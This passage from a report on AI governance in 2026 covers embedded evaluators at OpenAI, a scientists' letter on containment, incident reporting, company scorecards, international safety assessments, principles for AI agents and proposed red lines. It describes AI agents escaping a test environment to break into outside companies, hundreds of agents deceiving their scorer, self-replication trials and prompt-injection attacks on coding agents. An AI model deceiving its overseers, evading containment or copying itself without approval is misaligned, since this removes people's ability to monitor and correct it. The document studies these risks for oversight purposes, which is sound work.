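The investigation had good access and few redactions, but it took place after the damage and lasted less than one and a half working weeks. It was done by invitation, and nobody outside OpenAI could have insisted on it. Apollo Research argues that the usual outside testing could not have prevented the incident, which arose much earlier in development than the stage at which evaluators normally receive a model.

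Other companies disclosed similar accidents. According to The Canadian Press' *More damaging AI hacking incidents to come unless changes are made* (2026), Anthropic's models hacked into three organisations during testing, Google's Gemini model hacked three companies, and Meta's model hacked one. The damage appears to have been limited, but the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78* warns that it will probably take years to make computer security strong enough to contain AI reliably, while the models improve much faster.

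### The evaluators' conditions

On 12 September, the day of Amodei's essay on pacing the frontier, Sam Altman matched Anthropic's pledge by promising outside evaluators "employee-like access" at OpenAI. Six days later, the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of twelve research organisations, published *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter on what such promises should include. More than 100 people signed it. An embedded evaluator works temporarily inside the company but has a different employer.

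Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, who have signed many warnings about catastrophe, also signed the call for outside scrutiny of AI. So did Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist who doubts most such predictions, and Joy Buolamwini, best known for measuring bias in face-recognition software. People who disagree about how dangerous AI is can still agree that someone other than its developers should examine it, so this demand is easier to unite behind than a pause.

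The letter has five conditions:

- **Independence.** Evaluators keep full editorial control and disclose conflicts of interest. AI companies may not own or govern them, do other significant business with them, or make any payment depend on the findings.
- **A range of views.** Each company takes in several organisations with different expertise, and lets them make their disagreements known.
- **Transparency.** Evaluators publish their methods, findings and terms of access. The company may redact only for a limited time and only to protect things like security, privacy and critical intellectual property. Evaluators can also speak to the company's board without going through management.
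- **Protection from retaliation.** Evaluators need safeguards against lawsuits, and funding that will continue after they publish something unflattering.
- **Access.** Evaluators see the same systems, data and premises as the senior employees who do comparable risk assessments, apart from customers' sensitive data, and can talk to relevant staff one to one.

These conditions are much more specific than the principles that researchers endorsed at Asilomar in 2017, and someone could check a contract against most of them. The biggest gap is that a company could arguably meet all five conditions while deciding which of its ten procedures the evaluator examines, even though the fourth condition protects evaluators who choose "reasonable evaluation methods".

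Jacob Charnock and colleagues addressed that question three days later in GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*. They recommended starting with three areas: how a company monitors its own AI agents, what those agents may do, and whether its models are aligned, meaning they pursue the goals their developers intended. They also recommended that assessments run continuously, with detailed public reports at least every quarter. Apollo Research proposed in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that evaluators try to verify or falsify the developer's own safety claims. This gives evaluators a clear goal, although a company could respond by making fewer or weaker claims.

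Apollo Research also warned that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if companies ignore the findings. None of the five conditions requires a company to act on what an evaluator finds. The signers may have left this out because evaluators could not enforce it. They described their list as a minimum, to be "standardized, codified, and enforced" later.

### OpenAI's pilots

On 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things and receives rewards for good results. A team of six from Apollo Research will spend four months checking whether models try to subvert the controls on them and whether anyone would notice, according to Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce, a non-profit laboratory,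 is spending six weeks reviewing the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire, which analyses the internal workings of models, will help OpenAI's researchers monitor and debug training.

The table sets the known terms beside the conditions in the letter.

| Condition | Terms of the pilots |
|---|---|
| Independence | Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI approves the staff it sends |
| A range of views | Four organisations, each with its own subject |
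| Transparency | OpenAI may request redactions, and Transluce may not publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Protection from retaliation | Transluce can take disputes to an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board |
| Access | Selected models, records and staff |

Some of the terms are better than they look because they at least let readers learn where the gaps are. In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce promises to report which access requests OpenAI declined and how this affected the conclusions. It will also give the board committee the full, unredacted findings. Apollo Research can explain publicly how redactions limited its work, and OpenAI may not ask for a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable.

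But Transluce describes its access as "not comparable" to an employee's. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, objects that only two of the four organisations seem to have permission to talk to employees, and that none can read OpenAI's internal messages. A worried engineer is unlikely to speak freely under Apollo Research's access rules. Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee whom the company hasn't approved in advance, and it can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently.

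OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to more employees. Transluce plans a fuller assessment with broader access early in 2027, but the two organisations have not settled the details. It is too early to judge the results of the pilot, which began only in December.

METR's agreement gives the evaluator the most say over which questions to study. According to the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR will set its own priorities within the training run, but the agreement limits this phase to one run. Goodfire's agreement matches the letter least, since its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks it looks much like contract work, and relays a report that OpenAI considered buying the company for more than $5 billion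 before Goodfire declined. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme, which nobody forced OpenAI to start, but concludes, it seems rightly, that it does not meet Altman's promise. Anthropic's evaluators have also had limits on what they can publish, as METR's redacted assessment showed.

### How independent the evaluators are

Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* that the evaluators don't meet the letter's first condition themselves, because the members of the AI Evaluator Forum have close ties to the AI industry and to the charities of the effective altruism movement. That movement funds much of the work on catastrophic risks from AI. The same people sit on several organisations' boards, and some came from the companies they now assess. The chief executive of one member, Guidelight, used to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics.

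Bak-Coleman then criticized AEF-1, the forum's standard for independent evaluations, in December. The letter recommends AEF-1 as an example, and METR and Transluce use it. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026) argues that the standard's employment check misses people who recently left an AI company, consulted for one, or are awaiting a job offer from one. It also argues that the standard requires evaluators to disclose that a company's competitor owns them but does not expressly forbid the competitor from controlling them, and that it lets evaluators' donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies.

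These ties could bias evaluators in opposite directions. A donor who fears extinction from AI may prefer alarming findings, while someone who hopes for a job at OpenAI may prefer reassuring ones. Evaluators who share donors and career paths could also overlook the same things, so hiring four organisations from one circle provides less variety than hiring four unconnected ones. But few people outside that circle have the skills for this work, and METR has published findings that embarrassed both OpenAI and Anthropic.

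Longer cooling-off periods and fuller disclosure would fix many of the gaps that Bak-Coleman lists, and OpenAI's protocols for the pilots already cover conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods. Bak-Coleman's point about future access is harder to address, because even an evaluator with no money at stake knows that returning next year requires the company's permission. Bak-Coleman notes that embedding evaluators borrows from nuclear safety, where resident inspectors work inside power stations. In the United States, those inspectors are federal employees with a legal right to be there, so a plant's owner can't respond to a bad report by replacing them with more lenient inspectors.

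Legislators are considering rules closer to the nuclear model. News From The States' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that California and dozens of countries want mandatory audits of AI. The nearest existing rule is in the EU's Code of Practice, whose signers agree to have independent evaluators assess their riskiest models. They can skip this if the model is about as safe as one they have already assessed, or if they search for a qualified evaluator and can't find one. The second exception could matter a great deal while there are so few evaluators.

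### The October letter on containment

In October 2026, 420 scientists from 34 countries asked companies to make sure that the dangerous behaviour evaluators look for in AI can't reach anyone outside. *An Open Letter on AI and Cybersecurity from the Scientific Community* (2026) was signed by Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Computer security specialists were less prominent in earlier letters about AI, but many signed this one, including Dan Boneh of Stanford and Lorrie Cranor of Carnegie Mellon. David Lie, a University of Toronto professor who also signed, said in BetaKit's *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator* (2026) that the drafters had consulted people in both AI and computer security.

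The scientists made three recommendations:

- Anyone who develops, deploys or tests "cyber-capable" AI models should immediately adopt strong containment, and at first keep such models disconnected from the internet by default.
- An international body, set up in consultation with governments and experts, should standardise ways of giving models more access to the outside world safely, and keep a record of containment failures.
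- Companies must report security incidents involving a containment failure to that body, which would eventually make them public.

News reports made the proposal sound stronger than it is. Reuters' *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026) also describes a demand for independent oversight. The scientists wanted outsiders to write the standards and keep the register, but they did not propose letting the new body inspect or punish laboratories. They wrote that reporting "must" happen but did not say who would enforce this. In practice, each government would have to do so in its own country.

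The recommendation on isolation is more demanding, and its scope is unclear because the letter does not define "cyber-capable". Nearly every leading model can now find flaws in software, so applying the rule literally would take most commercial AI offline, which the signers can hardly have intended. The rule is much easier to defend if it applies mainly to models being tested, especially for hacking ability. Isolation would have made OpenAI's testing in July somewhat less realistic, but it would probably have protected Hugging Face.

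Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign. According to Reuters, he has argued that the recent incidents were mainly engineering failures and don't show that AI threatens humanity's existence. The signers anticipated part of this argument, writing that one could see the incidents as evidence of misaligned models or as "an irresponsible lapse in standard cybersecurity practices". They wanted work on both problems.

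LeCun is right that better isolation would have stopped the break-ins, and one can support isolation without believing in any danger of extinction. But METR's investigation suggests that the poorly built test environment explains only how the agents got out, not why hundreds of them worked together to deceive their scorer or why so few considered telling a human. Engineers already have the tools to fix the test environment, but nobody yet knows a reliable way to fix the agents' behavior. How much that behavior matters depends on whether containment can remain effective as models get better at finding ways around it.

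Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, told Reuters a few days before the letter came out that the AI Act was enough to address the risks from rogue AI systems. The Act does give the AI Office powers that the scientists' proposed body would lack, including the power to impose fines. But it applies to models that developers put on the European market, and it is less clear what it requires of an unreleased model that escapes during a test in California. The Act also can't produce a shared record of accidents outside Europe.

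### Reporting incidents

Most of what the public knows about the accidents of 2026 comes from companies that chose to disclose them. Laws in Europe and California now require developers to report some incidents, but their definitions may not cover a case like the one in July.

Under SB 53, developers report "critical safety incidents" to California's Office of Emergency Services. Most of the definition requires that somebody has died or been injured, or that a catastrophic risk has caused harm. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, but only outside a test designed to provoke such deception, and only if the behaviour shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Nobody was hurt in the Hugging Face incident, and a company could argue either way about whether the agents' behaviour met the deception clause. European rules fit the incident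 better, because the Code of Practice gives its signers five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model.

California also keeps the reports confidential and, from 2027, will publish only an annual summary without names. The scientists want incidents made public eventually "for both learning and accountability purposes". Accountability can make learning harder, because people are less frank about their mistakes when they might be punished for them.

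Aviation handles this conflict with separate channels. Since 1976, NASA has collected well over a million confidential reports of near misses and errors from American pilots and air traffic controllers. The aviation regulator usually waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reported it within ten days, and NASA removes identifying details before publishing anything. A different agency investigates crashes and names the airline.

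Aviation's anonymous error reporting would be harder to copy for frontier AI. Thousands of pilots might have made a given error, but only a few companies could have had tens of thousands of agents in a cybersecurity test, so removing the company's name would conceal little. Protection from penalties could still help, perhaps combined with a delay before publication, which would also give other developers time to fix the same weakness. The Paris Call, a voluntary declaration of November 2026, includes a promise to share alerts about serious incidents, but no international body yet keeps the mandatory register that the scientists asked for.

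### The White House accord and government testers

In September, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary accord at the White House. They agreed to set up internal controls, use an external auditor and make a board committee responsible for oversight. The accord deals with internal management rather than containment, and a company that does none of this faces no penalty. According to Reuters, the scientists behind the October letter argued that voluntary commitments were not enough.

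The plan resembles the financial reporting rules that American listed companies have followed since the Enron scandal. Those rules also combine internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. Companies pay their own auditors, which creates a conflict of interest, but the law requires the board's audit committee, rather than management, to choose the auditor. A public regulator inspects the auditors, and executives who knowingly certify false accounts can go to prison. An AI company under the accord faces none of these consequences. AI auditors also have no agreed standards comparable to those in accounting, so two of them could examine the same company and disagree about what counts as satisfactory.

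Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI presents its embedded assessments as fulfilling its commitments under the accord. He finds this plausible but notes that the company did not mention Altman's stronger promise of 12 September. The assessments seem to be the only substantial step so far that a signer has publicly connected to the accord. If companies measure themselves against the accord, it may already have lowered expectations, because an evaluator with limited access can count as an external auditor but not as the equivalent of an employee.

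Governments can also check AI developers. Britain's AI Security Institute, a state body with its own technical staff, has tested leading American companies' models before release since 2024. It doesn't depend on those companies for money, and it can handle classified information about weapons, which most private evaluators can't. But it has no legal right to see models, so companies choose whether to share them. In 2026 the Trump administration blocked American companies from giving the institute early access, then lifted the block on 11 October, two days before the scientists published their letter. A government evaluator can therefore lose access because of another government's decision, even when the company is willing to share its models.

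### Scoring the companies

Researchers without special access can still compare what companies promised with what they have published. The most detailed attempt covers an earlier set of eight White House commitments, which seven companies made in July 2023 and nine more had joined by the summer of 2024. These included testing before release, sharing information about risks, protecting model weights from theft and labelling AI-generated content.

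In 2025, Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang, Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani turned these commitments into a detailed scoring rubric and applied it to the public record of all 16 companies. The average score was just over half the possible points. OpenAI did best, with 83%. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where they averaged 17% and 11 of them scored zero.

A zero here means that the researchers found no public evidence that the company had kept its promise, though it may still have kept it. This matters most for security, because companies have good reasons not to describe their defences. Some of the 11 may protect their model weights well, and others have few weights worth stealing because they mostly build products on other companies' models. But a promise that nobody can check gives the public little assurance, and Wang and colleagues concluded that companies should disclose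 how they meet their commitments in a way others can verify.

The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index is broader and depends more on judgement. The institute's staff gather evidence on several dozen indicators, from public documents and from a questionnaire that they send to the companies, some of which don't answer. A panel of outside experts then grades each company in six areas, such as risk assessment, information sharing and current harms. The edition of December 2025 covered eight companies:

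| Company | Overall grade |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ |
| OpenAI | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C |
| xAI | D |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) | D |
| Meta | D |
| DeepSeek | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− |

The companies did worst on what the index calls existential safety, which includes whether a company has a credible plan for controlling AI that is smarter than people. None got higher than a D. The grades predate the accidents and the embedded assessments of 2026, so they are better evidence of the companies' habits than of their current precautions.

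The graders are not neutral. Stuart Russell, one of the eight panellists, signed the institute's calls for a pause and for a prohibition on superintelligence. Someone who believes that nobody knows how to control superintelligence will give every company trying to build it a bad mark for existential safety, however careful the company is. A reader who disagrees can look instead at the other areas, where the graders rely more on facts such as whether a company has published test results. The companies' ranking is probably more reliable than their grades, because the panel's general pessimism would lower all the grades together.

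A company can raise its score on both scorecards by disclosing more, without becoming any safer. The scorecards may also favour large Western firms with the staff to produce long policy documents in English. The 2023 commitments did not cover keeping agents inside a test environment, which is one reason the company with the highest score in 2025 could have the most notorious containment failure of 2026. A scorecard can only assess practices that its authors asked about and that companies chose to describe. The message board at OpenAI became known through the company's internal records, which Wang and colleagues could not see.

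## Shared scientific assessments and research priorities

Scorecards help people compare companies, but a government deciding how to regulate them also needs to know what AI can do, how it goes wrong and which precautions work. To help, scientists have written assessments, which gather and weigh what researchers already know, and research agendas, which list what they should find out next. An assessment might report, for example, that AI models can often distinguish tests from ordinary use, which makes the results less trustworthy. An agenda would then include developing tests that models can't distinguish.

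Three bodies of work on AI have had the widest international participation:

| | International AI Safety Report | UN scientific panel | Singapore Consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | Assessment | Assessment | Research agenda, with principles for AI agents |
| Origin | 2023 AI Safety Summit in Britain | UN General Assembly, 2025 | Government of Singapore, 2025 |
| Writers | Over 100 experts, led by Yoshua Bengio | 40 members, co-chaired by Bengio and Maria Ressa | Over 100 people from a conference |
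| Role of governments | Nominate advisers | Appoint the members | Send officials, who contribute |
| Disagreement | The text notes where experts differ | No member has to endorse every point | Contributors differ on how to rank the topics |

### How scientists write them

The obvious model for the two assessments is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which has reviewed climate science for the UN since 1988. Government delegates approve the summary of each IPCC report line by line, so they can't easily disown it later. But a full round of reports takes more than five years, which is too slow to be useful for AI. The experts on the AI assessments work faster and have more freedom. Governments advise on the International AI Safety Report, but the experts have full discretion over its content. Members of the UN panel serve in a personal capacity, "independent of any government,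 company or institution", according to a UN press release.

The Singapore Consensus began as a draft compiled from the International AI Safety Report and other lists of research priorities. Its writers sent the draft to a 14-member steering committee and all conference attendees, then revised it several times after written comments and in-person discussion.

Recording a disagreement can be more useful than finding wording that everyone accepts. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) gives two conflicting results on jobs. Among American workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI, employment fell by roughly 15% relative to others. Danish data show almost no effect on employment, hours or wages. The panel concluded that the same technology can have different effects under different institutions. Part of the gap may also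 come from whom the researchers studied, but averaging the two results would have hidden the question of why they differ.

Assessments usually avoid recommending policy. The UN panel describes its role as "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive", a phrase long associated with the IPCC. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* notes that the International AI Safety Report also makes no specific policy recommendations. One reason is that facts don't settle how much risk a society should accept. Two ministers can agree that users easily remove the safeguards from open-weight models, but one may want to restrict the models and the other to fund better defences. Another is that a government that would reject a recommendation may still use the facts.

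The UN panel did not keep strictly to this role. It wrote that companies need legal incentives to develop safer systems, and that AI agents are a change that "demands action". UN Secretary-General António Guterres, who was not bound by this role, told governments at the launch, "Do not wait" (United Nations, 2026).

### The International AI Safety Report

The countries that met at Bletchley Park in November 2023 asked for a shared scientific report on advanced AI. The British government commissioned it, and staff at Britain's AI Security Institute support the writers. An interim version came out in May 2024 and the first full edition in January 2025. Two shorter updates followed that autumn because AI changes too quickly for a yearly report to stay current.

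Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) published the second edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, on 3 February, shortly before a summit in India. Twenty-nine countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU had each nominated an adviser. The United States backed the first edition but declined to back this one, as Bengio confirmed.

The experts found that AI had improved quickly and that safety practices were not keeping up, according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*. Several AI systems had reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, sooner than many experts had predicted. Bengio told Transformer (2026) that some concerns had been "only theoretical until this year". Researchers had since seen early signs of deception, cheating and situational awareness, which includes a model recognising that it is being tested. The experts saw growing evidence of the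 abilities AI would need to escape human control permanently, but judged current abilities insufficient.

IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions* describes advice that developers combine several precautions, including tests for dangerous abilities and incident reporting. This advice is about managing risk, not what the law should be. The benefit of combining precautions depends on whether they fail for different reasons. If three safeguards each stop 80% of attacks and fail independently, 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8% of attacks get past all three, but if the same attacks defeat all three, 20% get through.

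The finding about human control dates from five months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. It may still be right, since people could take back anything the agents took over. But anyone who consulted the February edition in August would have found no mention of the most relevant incident so far.

### The UN panel and the Geneva dialogue

The UN General Assembly created the panel in August 2025. Its 40 members, chosen from more than 2,600 candidates, come from 37 countries, with two each from the United States, China and Germany. The United States voted against the appointments in February 2026. Most members are computer scientists, but Ressa is a journalist who shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 2021, and others study ethics or children's use of the internet.

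The panel published its preliminary report on 1 July 2026. Its central warning, like that of the International AI Safety Report, is that current safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities. The UN panel pays more attention to who controls the technology and who is left out. It reports that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, and China 15%. A total of 118 countries, mostly in the global South, take no part in the major discussions on governing AI.

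Some of these inequalities affect safety directly. Models produce unsafe answers more readily in languages with little machine-readable text than in English, so a company that tests only in English may overestimate how well it protects people who use other languages. Safeguards designed for American users may also miss a scam in East Africa that uses local languages and mobile money.

The panel also listed seven areas in which it could not yet draw confident conclusions. It doesn't know whether productivity gains on individual tasks will add up to gains for whole economies, or how much AI raises the risk that someone will deliberately start a pandemic. It found limited evidence on whether existing instruments for governing AI are effective. UN News (2026) reports that there are more than 40 such frameworks and ethical guidelines, and that they are rarely tested. The report omits military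 AI because the General Assembly limited the panel to civilian matters. Leaving out some of the most dangerous uses made agreement easier, as it did at Asilomar in 1975.

On 6 July the panel presented its findings in Geneva on the first day of the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a new UN meeting open to all 193 member states and to companies, academics and civil society. Delegates had received the report five days earlier. The meeting was for discussing cooperation and sharing experience, so the findings gave governments a common starting point but did not commit them to anything. Governments can also give the panel new tasks. The panel plans short briefs on urgent topics, and its next annual report will inform the second dialogue, in New York in May 2027.

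### The Singapore Consensus in 2025 and 2026

The first Singapore Consensus, from a conference in April 2025, sorted AI safety research into three areas: assessing risks, developing trustworthy systems, and controlling systems after deployment. The 2026 edition, from a conference on 18 and 19 May, keeps these and adds societal resilience, which means preparing society for the failures and misuse that the other precautions don't prevent. Examples include patching software faster, screening DNA orders, sharing incident reports and teaching people to recognise AI-generated scams.

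In the 2026 text, Bengio and colleagues say they added resilience because the number of incidents is growing. For example, researchers estimated that the number of photorealistic AI videos appearing to show child sexual abuse increased more than 260-fold between 2024 and 2025. Resilience is also the only one of the four areas that still helps once a dangerous open-weight model is in circulation. But it shifts part of the burden from developers to the hospitals, banks and schools that have to prepare for the damage.

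The updated research topics now include better ways to check the AI systems that companies use to supervise other AI systems, because developers have begun to automate their own safety oversight. They also include making the safeguards of open-weight models harder to remove, since these models have come close to the frontier.

The agenda covers seven policy areas, from cyberattacks to mental health, but does not rank them. A foundation with $10 million to spend could find plenty of worthwhile projects in it, but no advice on whether to prefer tests for biological weapons or protection for children. According to the agenda, contributors did not all agree on how to prioritise the research. Ranking the topics would probably have reduced agreement among them.

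### The ten principles for AI agents

The ten principles have no counterpart in the 2025 edition, which was about research. They cover what companies should do now when they build or use AI agents, and the authors derived them by comparing developers' practices with official guidance from several countries:

| Principle | Aim |
|---|---|
| Least privilege | The agent has only the access that its current task requires |
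| Traceable identity | Others can find out which agent acted, and on whose behalf |
| Auditability | Investigators can reconstruct what the agent did |
| Validated deployment | The company knows the agent's limits before relying on it |
| Adversarial resilience | The agent withstands attempts to hijack it |
| Multi-agent stability | Errors do not spread and grow as agents interact |
| Runtime assurance | The agent still behaves as it did when the company approved it |
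| Interruptibility | People can pause, redirect, stop and reverse what it does |
| Legibility | People can understand why it acted |
| Human oversight | People decide on the riskiest steps |

Suppose a furniture retailer wants an agent to handle returns. The quickest way is to give it an employee's account, which can read every customer's record, refund any amount and change prices. Under least privilege, the agent can see only the order in question and refund at most €200. It cannot pay out anything while it is reading the complaint, and its access ends when the case is closed. It needs a manager's explicit permission for anything further. The agent also runs in an isolated environment, so it cannot reach the retailer's other systems.

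Suppose a customer hides an instruction in a complaint to send the whole customer list to an outside address. The agent may well obey. The United Nations panel cites tests in which attackers who hid instructions in documentation or code tricked widely used coding agents in up to 84% of attempts. But this agent has no access to the list, so the attack fails. The main drawback for the retailer is that managers have to answer requests for permission, and they will be tempted to approve broad access permanently.

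Interruptibility matters when an agent does damage within its permissions. Suppose a retailer's agent misreads a new returns policy and starts refunding every order from March. The retailer needs a way to stop the agent that it cannot disable, so the switch must be outside the software the agent controls. A complete shutdown would leave customers with genuine complaints waiting, so the retailer should also be able to slow the refunds, or cut the agent off from the payment system while it continues to answer questions. The retailer has to decide in advance what triggers each step, such as 20 refunds in ten minutes.

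Stopping the agent does not recover the money, so the principle also covers reversing its actions. The retailer could hold each refund for a few hours before paying it, or have a person approve the large ones. However, Anthropic and the AI company Perplexity have both warned that people who see confirmation requests all day start approving them without reading them.

Several companies share responsibility. The agent's developer has to build the permission checks and the stop mechanism, the retailer has to set the limits, and the cloud provider supplies the isolated environment. If the retailer doesn't set limits, the developer's work achieves little. The EU's AI Act requires that people be able to interrupt AI systems it classes as high-risk. The Singapore principles are voluntary but apply to many more agents.

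### Acting before the evidence is clear

The UN panel and the International AI Safety Report both warn of an "evidence dilemma". By the time the evidence for a rule is clear, it may be too late for the rule to help, but a precaution taken early may turn out to be unnecessary or ineffective.

How long to wait depends on the size of the harm and on how soon it might come. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a safeguard costs 10 and fully prevents a harm of 100. Nobody knows whether the danger is real, but a year of research would settle it. A government that acts now pays 10 either way. One that waits pays nothing if the danger turns out not to be real. If it is real, the government pays 100 if the harm comes within the year, and otherwise 10 for the safeguard. Acting now is cheaper on average only if the harm is likely enough to come before the research is finished:

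| Chance that the danger is real | Chance of harm within the year that justifies acting now, if the harm is 100 | The same, if the harm is 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | No chance is high enough | Above 9% |
| 30% | Above 26% | Above 2% |
| 50% | Above 11% | Above 1% |

Waiting is often sensible when the possible harm is moderate, but when it is very large, even a small chance of being too late justifies acting on weak evidence. For the largest dangers from AI, however, experts disagree about every number in the table. The calculation also assumes that the safeguard works. A useless safeguard costs 10, prevents nothing and may persuade people that somebody has dealt with the problem.

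Acting on weak evidence does less harm when people can correct their mistakes, as NIH did when it relaxed its rules for recombinant DNA. Governments can also get evidence sooner by requiring incident reports or access for outside researchers. These requirements impose relatively little burden if the danger proves small, and they produce the evidence that later decisions need. Some warning signs are already public. Bengio and colleagues cite a study of a ChatGPT forum where posts about emotional dependence on the chatbot rose sharply nearly six months before the mainstream press reported the problem.

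Developers hold much of the other evidence. The UN panel notes that government experts mostly receive the test data that companies choose to share. A government that promises to regulate once the evidence is clear therefore lets the companies influence how long that takes.

### Signs of influence

The UN panel cites the International AI Safety Report, the Singapore Consensus drew part of its agenda from that report, and Bengio helped lead all three efforts. Agreement among the three is therefore weaker confirmation than agreement among unconnected groups would be.

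Their influence on research spending is harder to establish. In June 2026, Google DeepMind, the philanthropic organisation Schmidt Sciences and others announced an investment in research on the safety of interacting AI agents, a topic the Singapore authors list among the main open problems. But the announcement came less than four weeks after the Singapore conference, so the funders had probably already planned it. The Singapore authors wrote that investment in AI's capabilities continues to outpace safety efforts.

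The International AI Safety Report influenced California law indirectly, as one of many sources used by the expert group whose recommendations shaped SB 53. On AI agents, official guidance has so far mostly influenced the scientists, rather than the reverse. Singapore's regulator and China's industry ministry had already recommended least privilege when the Singapore authors adopted it as a principle. This agreement shows that the principle is widely acceptable, but not that the scientists persuaded anyone.

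The best evidence of cooperation between American and Chinese experts is the Singapore text. Its contributors include staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Alibaba, Huawei and ByteDance, as well as people from government bodies in Britain, China, Japan, South Korea and the EU. Nobody is listed as working for the US government. Western and Chinese scientists also meet in the International Dialogues on AI Safety. Americans play a minor role in other joint work. For example, *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance for the Well-being of Humanity* (Zeng, Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues, 2025) proposed a UN-centred system. The project had one leader from Beijing and one from Cambridge, England.

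There is also some joint technical work, which is harder than writing a text together. The Chinese company Alibaba and the American companies Cisco and Okta have drafted a technical standard for limiting what agents may do, which would help companies apply least privilege. This type of safety research suits rivals because sharing it gives away little competitive advantage. The Singapore Consensus compares it to Boeing and Airbus sharing safety information while competing for the same customers.

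According to the Singapore Consensus, existing methods such as monitoring AI systems and deliberately attacking them to find weaknesses could have prevented recent accidents. Researchers had predicted some prominent incidents and had known for years how to make them less likely. On AI-generated sexual images of children, the paper describes the science as comparatively mature and attributes the problem to a lack of common standards and a failure to adopt existing tools.

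They therefore recommend studying why companies leave out safeguards that already exist. Researchers can find the reasons, but it takes legislators, insurers or large customers to make it expensive to omit safeguards.

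## Red lines and proposals for international oversight

Legislators can make it expensive to leave out a safeguard, but only for companies in their jurisdiction. An AI agent that escapes from a test in one country can break into computers in any other, so some scientists want red lines, which are limits that apply everywhere regardless of the benefits of crossing them. Chinese and Western scientists agreed on a list of red lines in 2024, and in 2026 more than twenty governments asked for talks on an international body to oversee frontier AI. No international agreement yet sets such a limit on how companies build their models.

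### What makes a red line usable

Enforcing a red line requires a definition of what it prohibits, a test for whether someone has crossed it, a body to carry out the test, and a consequence for crossing it. The definition is harder to write than it may seem. In March 2024, for example, scientists meeting in Beijing proposed that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help. They feared that a model could keep spreading to new computers, so that nobody could switch it off.

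The word "copy" is already hard to interpret. Cloud services automatically start extra copies of a popular model when more customers arrive, without anyone approving each one, and nobody considers this dangerous. In the Hugging Face incident, an agent handed over to a successor, which came closer to what the scientists feared, but it seems to have passed on only its work, not the model's weights.

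The word "able" is harder still, because it covers what a model could do as well as what it does. In December 2024, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai reported that two open-weight models, from Meta and Alibaba, had started working copies of themselves in 50% and 90% of trials, and announced that AI had crossed the red line. But they had told the models to copy themselves and given them the weights and a computer to run on. A model on a company's guarded servers would first have to steal its own weights and find a computer elsewhere. Britain's AI Security Institute tests these steps separately. In 2025, the best model it tested had a better than even chance of succeeding within ten attempts in 15 of 20 groups of tasks, and models have improved a great deal since.

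A narrower rule would be easier to enforce. Suppose that no AI system may start a copy of a frontier model on computers outside its operator's control unless a named person has approved that copy. Cloud services could carry on as before, and the four parts might look like this:

| Part | Possible answer | Remaining difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | An unapproved copy outside the operator's control | A model could train a slightly different successor instead |
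| Test | Evaluators see whether the model tries to escape from a sealed network, and later search company records for unapproved copies | Models increasingly recognise tests, and a hidden copy may leave no record |
| Verifier | Independent evaluators with access to the records | No body has a right to this access in every country |
| Consequence | The developer shuts down the model and all its copies | Nobody can recall copies of an open-weight model |

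The narrower rule also leaves out the part about AI improving itself, which is much more controversial because companies already use AI to improve AI.

### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

The Beijing meeting was the second of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, at which Chinese and Western scientists talk for a few days and then publish a joint statement. Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and two Tsinghua University scientists, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang, convened the first near Oxford in October 2023. The Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023) reproduces the statement from that first meeting. The scientists asked developers to spend a third of their research budgets on safety, and governments to register powerful models, monitor large data centres and require outside audits. They also called for red lines,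 without listing them, and for the immediate shutdown of any system that crossed one, "including all copies".

Under the red lines agreed in Beijing, an AI system should not copy or improve itself, seek undue power, help people build weapons of mass destruction, carry out seriously harmful cyberattacks on its own, or mislead its developers about whether it could do any of these things. The signers included Zhang Peng, the head of the Chinese AI company Zhipu. Two months later, Zhipu joined the commitments made at the Seoul summit, but those let each company set its own thresholds.

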